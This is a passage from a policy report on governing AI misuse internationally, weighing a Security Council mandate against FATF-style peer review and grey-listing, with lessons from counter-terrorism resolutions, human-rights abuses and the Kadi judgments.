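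| Safeguard audits | Basic audits now, the strictest not yet | High | Poor after release | Mostly limited to who has access |
| Incident reports | Could start soon | Low to moderate | Poor | Depends on the laboratory |
| Whistleblower channels | Could start now | Low for companies, sensitive for governments | Useful before release | Weak, because few people know |

### Whether an unverified duty is worth having

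Verification researchers have good reason to doubt promises that nobody can check. The Soviet Union was an original party to the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years afterwards, as President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Harack and colleagues compare states to players in a prisoner's dilemma, who would both gain from cooperating but cannot rely on each other to do so. A mandate without checks might also be worse than none if it led governments to relax other precautions.

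One argument for unverified duties is that ordinary criminal law works without international inspectors. Prosecutors need offences to charge and police need contacts in other countries, and an unverified mandate could provide both. A regulator set up under such a mandate could also start keeping records that a later agreement might verify. Scher and Thiergart note that many of their verification methods would work for domestic regulation. A government could use them on its own companies without first persuading a rival to trust the equipment.

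The Soviet example concerned a government that broke a promise about its own weapons, so it is a weaker objection to a mandate on non-state actors than to the duties on leading developers, whose governments may want them to win. An unverified mandate is therefore reasonable where a state gains from complying whatever others do, but risky where complying would set it back against a rival. The monitoring committee could reduce the false assurance by stating what nobody has checked, much as the UN does when it explains the "X" in the matrix.

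### Which illustrative duties would survive

States are most likely to comply with the requirement in paragraph 1 to create a criminal offence. Creating the offence takes a state almost no effort, and each state wants to be able to arrest people who commit it. Other governments would also learn something about a state's compliance whenever they asked it for an extradition.

DNA screening needs to be checked, but a regulator can do this fairly cheaply by placing harmless test orders to see whether a seller reacts, without entering the company or reading its files. Each test shows only how the seller treated that order, but repeated tests would expose a seller that never screens.

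A breach of the optional ban on publishing dangerous weights would be unusually easy for other states to detect, because the weights would be public and they could test the file. They could not undo the publication, so the ban would help them assign blame and deter later developers more than it would protect them from the first release. Breaches of the promise in paragraph 7 not to refuse access to harmless systems would also be partly visible, since the people whom companies turned away could complain.

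A competent regulator could verify cloud providers' customer checks by inspecting the records. Foreign governments would see little of this and would have to trust the regulator. Outsiders would find it harder to judge how well a company protects its model weights, and the company itself may not notice a theft. Developers of closed models have a commercial reason to guard their weights, but the security they consider adequate may fall well short of what would stop a foreign intelligence service.

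The duty to report incidents would be weak on its own, because a company could often avoid embarrassment by saying nothing. If a user attacks another company, the victim may disclose it, but a user who quietly gets help with a pathogen leaves no such witness. Enforcing the duty would therefore depend heavily on whistleblowers and on a regulator's right to inspect logs.

Testing and safeguards would be the hardest requirements to verify. A national regulator could still usefully enforce them at home, but Washington and Beijing could not rely on each other's word that they had done so. The Council could at least require states to answer specific questions from its monitoring committee within a fixed time. Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right. Compliance with this duty would be easy to verify, since failing to answer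 would itself be the breach, but the duty would go further than Resolution 1540, which requested even the first report rather than requiring it.

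## Human rights in national implementation

A government can go further than a Security Council mandate requires and use it to justify laws against its critics, while inspectors look for governments that do less than it requires. UN human rights experts have documented such laws in counter-terrorism since Resolution 1373, so that resolution's history is the closest guide to how an AI mandate might affect people's rights.

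### A duty to punish an undefined crime

Paragraph 2(e) of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1373 (2001)* required all states to make terrorist acts serious crimes but did not define terrorism. Just Security's *An Undefined Defining Moment* recounts that Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who first chaired the Counter-Terrorism Committee (CTC), acknowledged within weeks that people were asking about the definition. He thought that whatever "looks, smells and kills like terrorism" was terrorism.

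Leaving "terrorism" undefined made quick agreement possible. Governments had long argued, and still argue, about whether it covers people who fight a foreign occupation, for example. *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (Fuhrer, 2026) reports that the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation wanted the definition to exclude such struggles when the UN Human Rights Council discussed it in March 2026.

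But courts need a definition of terrorism before they can convict anyone of it, so each government supplied its own. The CTC then asked states which laws they had passed, and a government could report a very broad law as easily as a narrow one. If critics objected, it could reply that the Council had ordered it to legislate. *Defining terrorism*, a guide for parliaments (Castillo, 2026), counts vague or overly broad definitions among the most common sources of human rights violations in counter-terrorism.

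Ethiopia's anti-terrorism law of 2009 made it a crime, punishable by 10 to 20 years in prison, to publish a statement "likely to be understood" as encouraging terrorism, even indirectly. The wording closely follows a British law of 2006 but omits its requirement that the publisher intend to encourage terrorism or be reckless about doing so. In July 2012 an Ethiopian court sentenced the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years under the 2009 law, after he wrote about whether the Arab uprisings might spread to Ethiopia. The country replaced the law in 2020.

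Saudi Arabia's 2014 terrorism law defined terrorism to include acts meant to disturb public order or, in a common English translation, to "insult the reputation of the state". That July the country's terrorism court sentenced Waleed Abu al-Khair, a human rights lawyer, to 15 years on charges that included founding an unlicensed organisation. A new law in 2017 dropped the phrase about reputation but criminalised some criticism of the king and crown prince.

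A Turkish law of December 2020 is even more relevant to an AI mandate, because its title refers to financing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Most of its articles dealt with other matters, including the supervision of charities and other associations. It let the interior minister suspend an association's staff once prosecutors had charged them with offences such as financing terrorism, before any conviction.

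### Later corrections

The Council mentioned human rights only once in Resolution 1373, in a passage on asylum seekers. In Resolution 1456 of January 2003, it declared that states must ensure their counter-terrorism measures comply with international law, in particular human rights, refugee and humanitarian law. It repeated the point in Resolution 1535, when it created CTED, the CTC's expert staff.

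The UN Security Council came closest to defining terrorism in paragraph 3 of *Resolution 1566 (2004)*, adopted after the school siege in Beslan, Russia. The paragraph describes criminal acts that meet three conditions. The offender must intend to kill or seriously injure someone, or must take hostages. The purpose must be to terrorise the public, intimidate a population or compel a government or international organisation to act. The act must also be an offence under the existing treaties against terrorism.

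A newspaper column about protests would meet none of these conditions. But the paragraph begins with "Recalls", and the Council did not order states to narrow their laws to match it. Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia passed the laws described above years later.

CTED added human rights officers to its staff, and in 2006 the CTC adopted guidance on including human rights in CTED's daily work. *Promotion and protection of human rights and fundamental freedoms while countering terrorism* (Scheinin, 2010) examined whether these steps had changed what the committee asked governments. Martin Scheinin, a law professor who was then the UN's independent Special Rapporteur on the subject, had already studied about 640 national reports from before November 2005, and he now added about 100 from the following four and a half years.

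He found a similar pattern in both periods. In a few cases the committee had explicitly encouraged governments to respect human rights, but many more of its questions seemed to favour measures that could threaten rights if they lacked proper safeguards. For example, it asked how states monitored charities but did not mention freedom of association. He found no public record of the committee trying to narrow politically motivated definitions of terrorism.

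The committee did ask about human rights when it followed up on Resolution 1624 of 2005, on incitement to terrorism. Many governments listed the treaties they had ratified, gave a general assurance or did not answer. Scheinin acknowledged that the committee's confidential work, including country visits, might be better than its published questions. He also praised the committee's 2009 technical guide, which gave specific human rights advice for each duty.

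He reached a much harsher legal conclusion, that Resolution 1373 went beyond the Council's powers and continued to put human rights at risk, whatever justification it had in 2001. He wanted the Council to replace it and two related resolutions with a single text not adopted under Chapter VII, but the Council did not do so.

### Foreign fighters, passenger data and biometrics

In September 2014, when thousands of foreigners were joining Islamic State in Syria and Iraq, the Security Council added to states' counter-terrorism duties. Resolution 2178 required them to criminalise travel for terrorism, including funding or organising it. A person could commit the offence by boarding a plane, long before any violence, so a fair conviction depended on proof of intent and on what the state called terrorism. The Council also encouraged action against "violent extremism", but defined neither that term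 nor terrorism.

In the same resolution the Council called on states to make airlines send them passengers' details in advance. In Resolution 2396 of December 2017 it made this mandatory and also required states to develop the ability to analyse booking records and to build systems for collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints and facial images, to identify terrorists.

Resolution 2396 refers to human rights several times, but a rule that limits biometric data to identifying terrorists protects few people in a country that calls its peaceful opponents terrorists. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a later Special Rapporteur, observed that the Council referred loosely to "terrorists" as well as foreign fighters, which let governments apply the measures to a wide range of people. In *Impact of measures to address terrorism and violent extremism on civic space* (2019), she welcomed the CTC's 2018 guidance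 on rights but thought the danger would remain while states could define terrorism as they liked.

She also tried to measure the misuse. Of the relevant letters that the Special Rapporteurs had sent about alleged abuses since 2005, 66% concerned the use of counter-terrorism or similar security measures against civil society. She concluded that misuse was built into these measures, and she thought her figures probably missed many cases. The 66% figure shows that such complaints were common, but it is a share of the cases that people brought to a human rights expert, so it cannot show what share of terrorism prosecutions were abusive.

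The problem extends beyond authoritarian countries. PACE (2025), the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, cites an EU agency's warning that some member states might extend counter-terrorism measures to non-violent movements, protests and non-governmental organisations. Eric Rosand defended Security Council legislation in 2004 but later co-wrote *Counterterrorism and the United Nations Security Council Since 9/11* (Rosand, Millar and Chowdhury Fink, 2022), which argues that the Security Council side-stepped the definition of terrorism and overlooked human rights.

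### The Kadi judgments

The Security Council also named individual suspects without a trial. Under Resolution 1267 and its successors, a committee of diplomats kept a list of people linked to al-Qaida or the Taliban whose assets every state had to freeze. In October 2001 it listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman. The European Union froze his assets through its own regulation, and nobody showed him the evidence.

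In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled that regulation as it applied to him. The court found that the EU had denied him a hearing and effective judicial review, and had unjustifiably restricted his right to property. It held that the EU had to respect fundamental rights even when carrying out a Security Council order, but it did not rule on the Security Council's resolution itself. It gave the EU up to three months to correct the violations.

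The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and kept his assets frozen. He sued again and won in 2010. The Court of Justice upheld that result in July 2013, ruling that judges must check whether enough evidence supports at least one of the stated reasons. By then the UN committee had removed him from its list.

After the 2008 judgment, the Security Council still required European governments to freeze assets that EU law might not let them freeze. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to receive requests for removal from the list. Scheinin objected that the Ombudsperson could neither overturn a listing nor recommend that the committee do so. In 2011 the Council gave the Ombudsperson the power to recommend removal. After such a recommendation, the person comes off the list unless the whole committee disagrees or a member refers the case to the Council.

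The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson soon after the judgment, which suggests that the ruling helped. A UN summit had also added pressure by calling for fair procedures in 2005.

### Laws that governments might have passed anyway

Repressive governments could misuse counter-terrorism laws without a Council mandate. Turkey passed its main anti-terrorism law in 1991, ten years before Resolution 1373, and prosecutors were already using it against journalists in the 1990s. Figures from the organisation Front Line Defenders also support this defence of the Council, though Ní Aoláin cites them to show misuse. In the organisation's 2018 cases, 58% of the human rights defenders who faced charges were charged under security legislation, but terrorism charges accounted for only 9 of those 58 percentage points. Most of the other security charges were for offences such as sedition,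 insulting the state or spreading false news.

The resolutions also helped close gaps. The convention against terrorist financing grew from four parties in September 2001 to 173 by 2010. Scheinin argues that this made a permanent Council order unnecessary. The growth could equally show that the order worked, because the Council had urged states to join the convention in Resolution 1373. *The Legal Black Hole in United Nations Counterterrorism* (Global Observatory, 2021) says the resolutions produced much valuable law and cooperation, but that the lack of a definition of terrorism made cooperation harder, since many extradition treaties require an act to be a crime in both countries.

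To separate the Council's influence from governments' own wishes, researchers would need to compare earlier bills with the laws passed after a resolution and see which clauses prosecutors used. They could also compare governments that were equally repressive beforehand but legislated at different speeds. The figures Ní Aoláin collects are less precise. At least 140 governments adopted counter-terrorism laws between 2001 and 2018, and at least 47 countries passed laws on foreign fighters between 2013 and 2017. The second period begins before Resolution 2178, and the rise of Islamic State gave governments their own reasons to act.

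The Council probably caused some of these laws, or at least hastened them. Governments chose the worst wording themselves; the Council had not asked Saudi Arabia, for example, to protect the state's reputation. It is unclear how much the resolutions helped governments deflect criticism. An AI mandate with a clear definition would not stop a determined government from passing such a law, but it would make it harder to claim that the Council required it.

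### What an AI mandate could lead to

A mandate limited to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would be safer for human rights than Resolution 1373 in one respect, because governments would find it much harder to label a newspaper article a biological weapon than to label it support for terrorism. The greater risk to human rights therefore probably comes from the controls on AI services, research and publication.

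The duties to apply safeguards and report incidents would encourage developers to monitor what users ask. A journalist investigating a nerve gas attack may ask many of the same questions as someone planning one. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 100 of whom are planning to make such a weapon. Its filter catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000. It would flag 90 planners and about 500,000 innocent people:

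90 ÷ 500,090 ≈ 0.018%

Only about one flagged user in 5,600 would be dangerous. Even if the filter wrongly flagged only one user in 100,000, about 98% of those flagged would be innocent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why companies should not send every flagged conversation to the police. Ní Aoláin warns that laws against viewing terrorist material can catch journalists and researchers if the offence does not require terrorist intent. A law against asking a chatbot certain questions could catch them too.

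A government could extend the identity checks on cloud customers and DNA buyers to everyone who uses a chatbot. It could then find out who had asked about a banned political party or how to leave the country. The Council could also widen the duty, as it did with passenger data in just over three years.

Licensing would give officials power over scientists. A ministry could refuse a licence to a university that had embarrassed the government, or give access only to state laboratories. Independent safety testers would commit no crime under the illustrative text, but without a licence they might have to stop testing.

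Limits on publishing code and models may restrict the freedom to share information through any medium, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. The Covenant allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as national security or public health. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less clear whether this protection covers model weights, which are long lists of numbers that people cannot read as they read code. A ban on publishing a model that tests show can help make a pathogen might well count as necessary under the Covenant, but a ban on all open-weight models, or on papers about their weaknesses, would be much harder to defend.

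### Safeguards for the text

The safeguards should be in a binding paragraph from the start. An eighth paragraph of the illustrative resolution might read:

> 8. *Decides* that, in carrying out this resolution, States shall:
>
> (a) apply paragraph 1 only to nuclear explosive devices and to weapons prohibited by the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention;
>
> (b) not treat anyone as an offender under paragraph 1 for asking a question or publishing information unless they had the intention or knowledge required by that paragraph;
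>
> (c) obtain a user's messages or identity only where this is necessary and proportionate to investigating a particular suspected offence, and only with a court's approval, which in an emergency may be given up to 72 hours afterwards;
>
> (d) give anyone whose research or publication they restrict the reasons for the restriction and a right of appeal to an independent court;
>
> (e) end any power to collect users' data under this resolution after three years, unless the legislature renews it after a public report on its use.

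Parts (a) and (b) correct the clearest mistake in Resolution 1373. Ben Saul, the current Special Rapporteur, proposed a similarly narrow definition of terrorism in January 2026. According to Fuhrer, he would limit it to hostage-taking and crimes that intentionally cause death or serious injury, and exclude humanitarian work and protests that do not cause death. Castillo's proposed definition includes religious motives, but Saul would leave them out because naming them can stigmatise believers. An AI mandate can avoid this dispute, because someone who intends to make a biological weapon is dangerous whatever the motive.

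According to Fuhrer, several organisations told the Human Rights Council that a better definition would not be enough. They are probably right, because a government can bring false charges under a narrow law. The monitoring committee could make such charges more awkward for governments by asking every state how many people it had charged under paragraph 1 and which weapon each was accused of trying to make, then publishing the answers. Scheinin similarly recommended that the CTC replace its general human rights question with specific ones.

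The words "necessary and proportionate" in part (c) would achieve little on their own. Governments have accepted general promises to respect rights since 2003 without having to change much. The requirement for court approval is more useful, because someone outside the police must review the reasons before the police read a user's messages.

The Kadi case is good evidence for part (d). Judges who could annul the measure obtained changes that years of criticism had not, although Kadi took more than a decade to clear his name. But Kadi could rely on independent courts. In Saudi Arabia, a court sentenced Abu al-Khair, so a right of appeal may do little for people in the countries where governments misuse these laws most.

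Expiry dates on surveillance powers have a mixed history. The US Congress set one for section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the National Security Agency used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed the power several times while the public did not know about the bulk collection. Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013, and the next expiry date, in June 2015, forced Congress to act. Congress then ended the bulk collection. Part (e) therefore requires a public report before renewal. It also leaves the renewal decision to each national legislature, so no permanent member could veto the end of a surveillance power.

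The sponsors would have to defend this paragraph in the negotiations. In February 2026 the Council renewed the team that monitors sanctions on the Taliban, and Russia complained that the text was "strikingly overpopulated" with content not directly linked to the sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes 12-Month Extension of Monitoring Team Supporting Taliban Sanctions Committee* (2026). Russia also called attempts to shift attention to human rights counterproductive, but it still voted in favour. Rights language can therefore be adopted despite such objections, though governments would probably resist court approval more than a general reference to human rights. If the sponsors had to make a concession, they could drop the expiry date before the narrow definition or the right of appeal.

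## Peer review and grey-listing as an alternative

Governments that want common rules on AI could bypass the Security Council by forming a group, agreeing on standards among themselves and pressing everyone else to meet them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has done this for illicit finance since 1989, without a treaty or any legal power over the countries it reviews. It has a staff of 65, according to Lawfare, not many more than the 52 posts CTED had in 2022.

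### How FATF works

The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other governments created FATF (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*). Within a year it had published forty recommendations against money laundering, and it later extended its work to the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It still has only about forty members, but nine regional bodies that copy its methods have brought most other countries to accept the same standards. This commitment is political, and each country's parliament has to turn it into law.

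Members then review one another. Experts from other governments and international organisations visit a country, working from a handbook of nearly 200 pages. They judge separately whether the country has the right laws and whether those laws get results, such as money-laundering prosecutions. The government can dispute the draft report before the members discuss it and FATF publishes it. FATF's reports give outsiders much more information than the 1540 matrix, which mostly covers laws, or CTED's findings, which mostly stay confidential.

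A country that does badly enters a follow-up process and usually gets about a year to fix the worst problems. If it fails, FATF can put it on the grey list. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) describes grey-listed countries as having "committed to resolve swiftly" their weaknesses within agreed deadlines. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar were on a separate blacklist in October 2026. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) notes that grey-listing does not by itself oblige American banks to make extra checks on every customer with links to the country. Most of the pressure therefore depends on what banks and investors choose to do.

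### Côte d'Ivoire from listing to exit

FATF grey-listed Côte d'Ivoire on 25 October 2024 for weaknesses in detecting and preventing illicit transactions, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). The government agreed to an action plan, strengthened its supervision of banks, improved access to information on who owns companies, and increased investigations and prosecutions for money laundering and terrorist financing.

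On 19 June 2026 FATF decided that the country had substantially completed the plan. Assessors then visited to check that the reforms were in use and likely to last, and FATF removed the country from the list on 30 October 2026, two years and five days after adding it. The regional body for West Africa will continue to work with the government.

The 1540 Committee has no equivalent of this timetable, and some states have yet to send it a first report. The increase in prosecutions shows that Côte d'Ivoire did more than pass laws, but criminals may still be laundering as much money there as before.

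### Effects on capital and on laws

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, explains how a list with no legal force could change a country's laws. Banks and investors treat a listing as a sign of risk and may restrict capital to listed countries, which gives their governments a reason to comply. Her later book describes officials and industry groups in the Philippines and Thailand who pushed for reform because they feared their countries would be listed.

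Researchers disagree about how much grey-listing affects capital flows. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies. They used lasso, a machine-learning method, to select which other influences on capital flows to control for, and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

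Lagarda and Verastegui, writing for the Inter-American Development Bank, found that inflows fell by much less, 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also compared flows just before and after FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Kida and Paetzold appear to measure flows against quarterly GDP too, so their estimate is three to six times as large. For a country that produces $20 billion in a quarter, the newer estimate means losing $260 million to $520 million of inflows, and the older one about $1.5 billion.

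Even the smaller estimate may be too high. Morse found that listing reduced cross-border bank lending by about 15%, but missing data had left only ten listed countries in her sample. A later reanalysis dropped the control variables with missing data, which brought in all 47 countries listed during the period. The estimated fall shrank to less than 3% and was no longer statistically significant. The reanalysis also found no significant drop in foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. One possible reason is that banks consult dozens of lists and buy detailed risk profiles of individual customers, so they learn little from a grey-listing.

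Governments may therefore be reforming out of fear of a loss that is often small. The threat of listing can still work, but FATF has had decades to build its reputation, and a new AI list would start without one.

Reform can also be superficial. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. In field experiments by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, banks, including some in the leading financial powers, offered their services to fictitious customers whose profiles should have alarmed them. In October 2026 FATF's president said that reviewers had rated effectiveness low for 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Poverty probably explains much of that figure,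 and FATF's members agreed at their meeting that month to tailor assessments to countries with little capacity.

None of these studies measures whether listing reduces crime. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results do not show whether money laundering has decreased. An AI group that copied the method could expect more laws, and perhaps more active regulators, but it could not infer from FATF's experience that fewer people would misuse AI.

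### Charities, banks and uneven treatment

Grey-listing can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Just Security's *Civil Society Donors Should Heed the Risks of FATF Grey List-Induced Panic* summarises research on eight countries by the Civic Advisory Hub, an African policy group. Charities in all eight reported frozen accounts, inaccessible funds or sudden demands for more paperwork. In Cameroon, the World Bank paid out only 8% of the money for one large programme because checks had become more onerous. Banks often kept blanket restrictions even where national assessments had rated most charities low-risk.

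Kenya's case shows that grey-listing can produce legislation quickly, but that the legislation can be harmful. FATF grey-listed the country in February 2010 and warned it in June 2012, and by October it had enacted a new terrorism law. States have taken far longer to implement Resolution 1540. But Just Security cites the Kenyan law as an example of rushed legislation that restricts civil society, and reports that repression continued in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria after FATF delisted them. FATF's Recommendation 8 calls for focused and proportionate measures on charities, and FATF acknowledged in 2021 that its standards had harmed some of them. The research covers only eight countries, all in Africa, so it does not show how common the harm is worldwide.

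Critics also complain that FATF is gentler with rich countries. Afronomicslaw (2024) notes that FATF had not listed Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg or Japan, although all rank among the leading suppliers of financial secrecy. It also argues that Canada deserved a negative assessment after studies revealed widespread money laundering in British Columbia. A secrecy ranking does not measure the same thing as a FATF review, and FATF has grey-listed European countries such as Monaco and Bulgaria, but it has never grey-listed a member of the G7, which founded it.

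### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed proposal for applying this approach to AI. It proposes that governments create an International AI Organization to certify countries, leaving each country's regulator to deal with its companies. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter a laboratory, which should make the system more acceptable to governments worried about industrial secrets. A country without the staff to monitor its own companies could ask the organisation to do it.

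Members would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. The organisation could make these bans a condition of certification, so that a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. This would counter the usual temptation to leave enforcement to other governments.

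The proposal excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. This exclusion matters little for a rule against private misuse, since a mandate modelled on Resolution 1540 would exclude those systems too.

FATF presumes that a country is acceptable until a review finds otherwise, whereas a certification system shuts a country out until it qualifies. About 180 countries with no leading AI developer would have to obtain a certificate to protect their trade, even though the rules mostly concern companies elsewhere. A grey list would affect them only if a problem arose. The organisation could get much the same result by certifying these countries automatically once they had created the criminal offence and named a contact point.

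*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* later proposed dropping the ban on goods made with uncertified AI but keeping the restriction on chips. An international agency would certify national regulation, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The chip restriction is easier to enforce, because customs officers can identify a chip more easily than they can tell whether someone used an uncertified model to design a car. No government has set up either system.

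### What would replace access to banking

Almost every country needs foreign banks, and those banks can restrict customers from a particular country without waiting for a government to vote. No form of pressure available in AI works quite as well.

Chips come closest, because a handful of countries control their design and manufacture. A government planning large data centres would take the threat of losing access to chips seriously. But chips already delivered would keep working, and a government with no such plans would lose little. China would have less to fear than most, since the United States already restricts which chips it can buy.

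A cloud provider could withdraw its service from a country within days. That would affect universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses as well as AI developers, much as grey-listing affects charities. The founders could limit the damage by restricting only customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model. But if they threatened providers with heavy fines, some would probably drop whole countries to be safe, as banks have done.

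Access to rich consumer markets matters most to developers that want to sell abroad. The European Union could bar a listed country's companies from offering AI services in its market, and it may be the only founder with a market large enough to worry American companies. An import ban on all goods made with AI would be much harder to apply and might conflict with trade law. Trager and colleagues themselves observe that global supply chains can make AI products nearly inscrutable to regulators.

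None of this would work well against a published open-weight model. A developer in a listed country may not want foreign chips or foreign customers, and people abroad can download its model even if the country is listed.

DNA screening is a better fit, because synthetic DNA is shipped by post. If a country let its companies sell unscreened DNA, the members could refuse those companies' parcels until the country passed a law requiring screening. The companies would lose most of their foreign customers, while honest laboratories could easily use other suppliers. For biological weapons, this might be the group's most practical form of pressure, and it wouldn't require agreement about advanced chips.

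### The founders and China

Trager and colleagues hope for a broad agreement but suggest that a smaller group start in parallel. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the proposal written by Trager, Kreps and Harack, says that a few major players might be enough to begin. The G7 is the obvious candidate for this group because it founded FATF. Another is the network of AI safety institutes that nine countries and the European Commission launched in November 2024, which already compares methods for testing models.

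Any such group would be weak without the United States, which has the leading developers and much of the control over chips. Washington has rejected global governance of AI, but it might object less to a club of allies than to a UN body, especially if the club's standards resembled American practice. Without American support, the EU and Britain could still start reviewing each other's regulators and DNA sellers, but they would have little influence over the most capable models.

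China joined FATF in 2007, eighteen years after it began, so a country left out at the start may still join later. But China's banks had a strong reason to want acceptance abroad, whereas its AI companies already sell widely without a certificate. Beijing also has its own organisation in Shanghai to promote. China would probably refuse to join a group whose members continued to restrict its access to chips, and the United States would probably refuse to lift those restrictions in return for a certificate.

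If China stayed out, the members would have to decide whether to grey-list the country that publishes many of the strongest open-weight models. If they did, developing countries that rely on those models because they are cheap would face pressure to stop. Many would refuse, and two rival sets of standards could result. Inviting China as a founding member would avoid this, but the standards would take longer to negotiate and would probably be weaker.

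### A leading state that fails its review

FATF has already dealt with powerful countries that did poorly in its reviews. Reviewers found serious gaps in Japan's laws in 2008. In June 2014 FATF publicly criticised Japan for failing to close them, and the Japanese parliament passed new laws that November. Public criticism was apparently enough to make Japan act, but FATF took almost six years to issue it.

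The American case is less encouraging. In 2016 FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating on the transparency of company ownership, but did not grey-list it. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to disclose their owners. The law took effect in 2024, and FATF raised the rating. In 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. FATF adopted a new review of the United States in October 2026 and was due to publish it in December, according to The Tribune.

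An AI group would have more trouble, because the country under review might control whatever the group would use to pressure it. Nobody could threaten the United States with the loss of American chips. FATF also decides by consensus, so a member takes part in the decision on its own listing and can resist it. The founders of an AI group could exclude a country from the vote on its own case and publish every review automatically. Trager and colleagues would give seats on the board to technical experts, civil society and countries without frontier AI, which should make it harder for the leading states to protect one another. But the states with the most to lose would have to accept these rules at the start, and could leave later if they disliked the outcome.

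### Comparison with a Council mandate

The right-hand column relies on FATF's record, so for AI it is an inference.

| | Council mandate | Peer review group |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months to adopt if the permanent members agree, then years of national legislation | Standards perhaps within a year, but FATF took eleven years to start listing countries |
| Reach | All 193 UN members at once, in law | The founders first, others over many years |
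| Depth of review | Mostly laws, under Resolution 1540 | Laws and results, with a visit and a published report |
| Pressure | Publicity, or sanctions the Council is unlikely to use | Lost trade or services, mainly a threat to smaller economies |
| Legitimacy | Authority from the UN Charter, but 178 states have no vote | No authority over outsiders, who had no say in the standards |
| Exposure to a veto | Any permanent member can stop it | Nobody can stop the founding, but members can block listings |

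The group's main advantages are its deeper reviews and its freedom from the Security Council veto. Russia could not stop the G7 from forming such a group, and FATF kept operating after it suspended Russia's membership in 2023. The group could also revise its technical standards when models changed, without reopening a Council resolution.

Peer review and grey-listing have a doubtful advantage in legitimacy over a Council mandate. Supporters can argue that countries accept FATF's standards voluntarily, while a Council order binds them regardless of consent. But a government that adopts a standard because it fears losing foreign capital has not meaningfully consented. In 2004 India objected to fifteen states making law for the rest, but the General Assembly had elected ten of those fifteen, whereas the founders of an AI group would have chosen themselves.

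A small group that included the leading developers' home countries might do almost as well as the Council on testing and safeguards. But only the Council could, in a single vote, require every country to create the criminal offence.

### The two systems together

Governments already combine binding Council mandates with peer review in finance. The Council orders states to freeze the assets of people and companies it links to terrorism or to North Korea's weapons programmes. FATF's Recommendations 6 and 7 set detailed standards for carrying out those orders, and its reviewers check whether each country can freeze the assets quickly. In Resolution 1617 of 2005, the Council "strongly urged" all states to implement FATF's recommendations. A country that ignores the Council's financial sanctions can therefore end up on FATF's lists. In October 2026, FATF repeated its call on Iran to criminalise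 terrorist financing and set up a system of targeted financial sanctions, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

This arrangement can survive a deadlock in the Council. After Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts on North Korea in March 2024, FATF's reviewers could still assess whether countries were able to freeze North Korean assets. But they could not replace the panel, which had investigated actual breaches. FATF also covers only the financial side of proliferation, so its reviewers do not check how a country secures its pathogens.

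For AI, the Council could order states to criminalize using AI to build these weapons, and leave the testing of models to a peer review group. Permanent members would have little to fear from such an order for their own companies. The group could start with DNA screening and a few willing regulators, then add duties for developers as its members learned what they could check. The Council might later urge all states to follow the group's standards, as it did with FATF's standards fifteen years after they first appeared.

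Developing countries would have good reason to object if the Council endorsed rules that a few rich countries had written. The founders could reduce that problem by involving regional bodies while the standards were still being drafted, instead of asking them to promote a finished text. If a permanent member vetoed the endorsement, the group would lose some authority with outsiders, but its members could continue to review one another.
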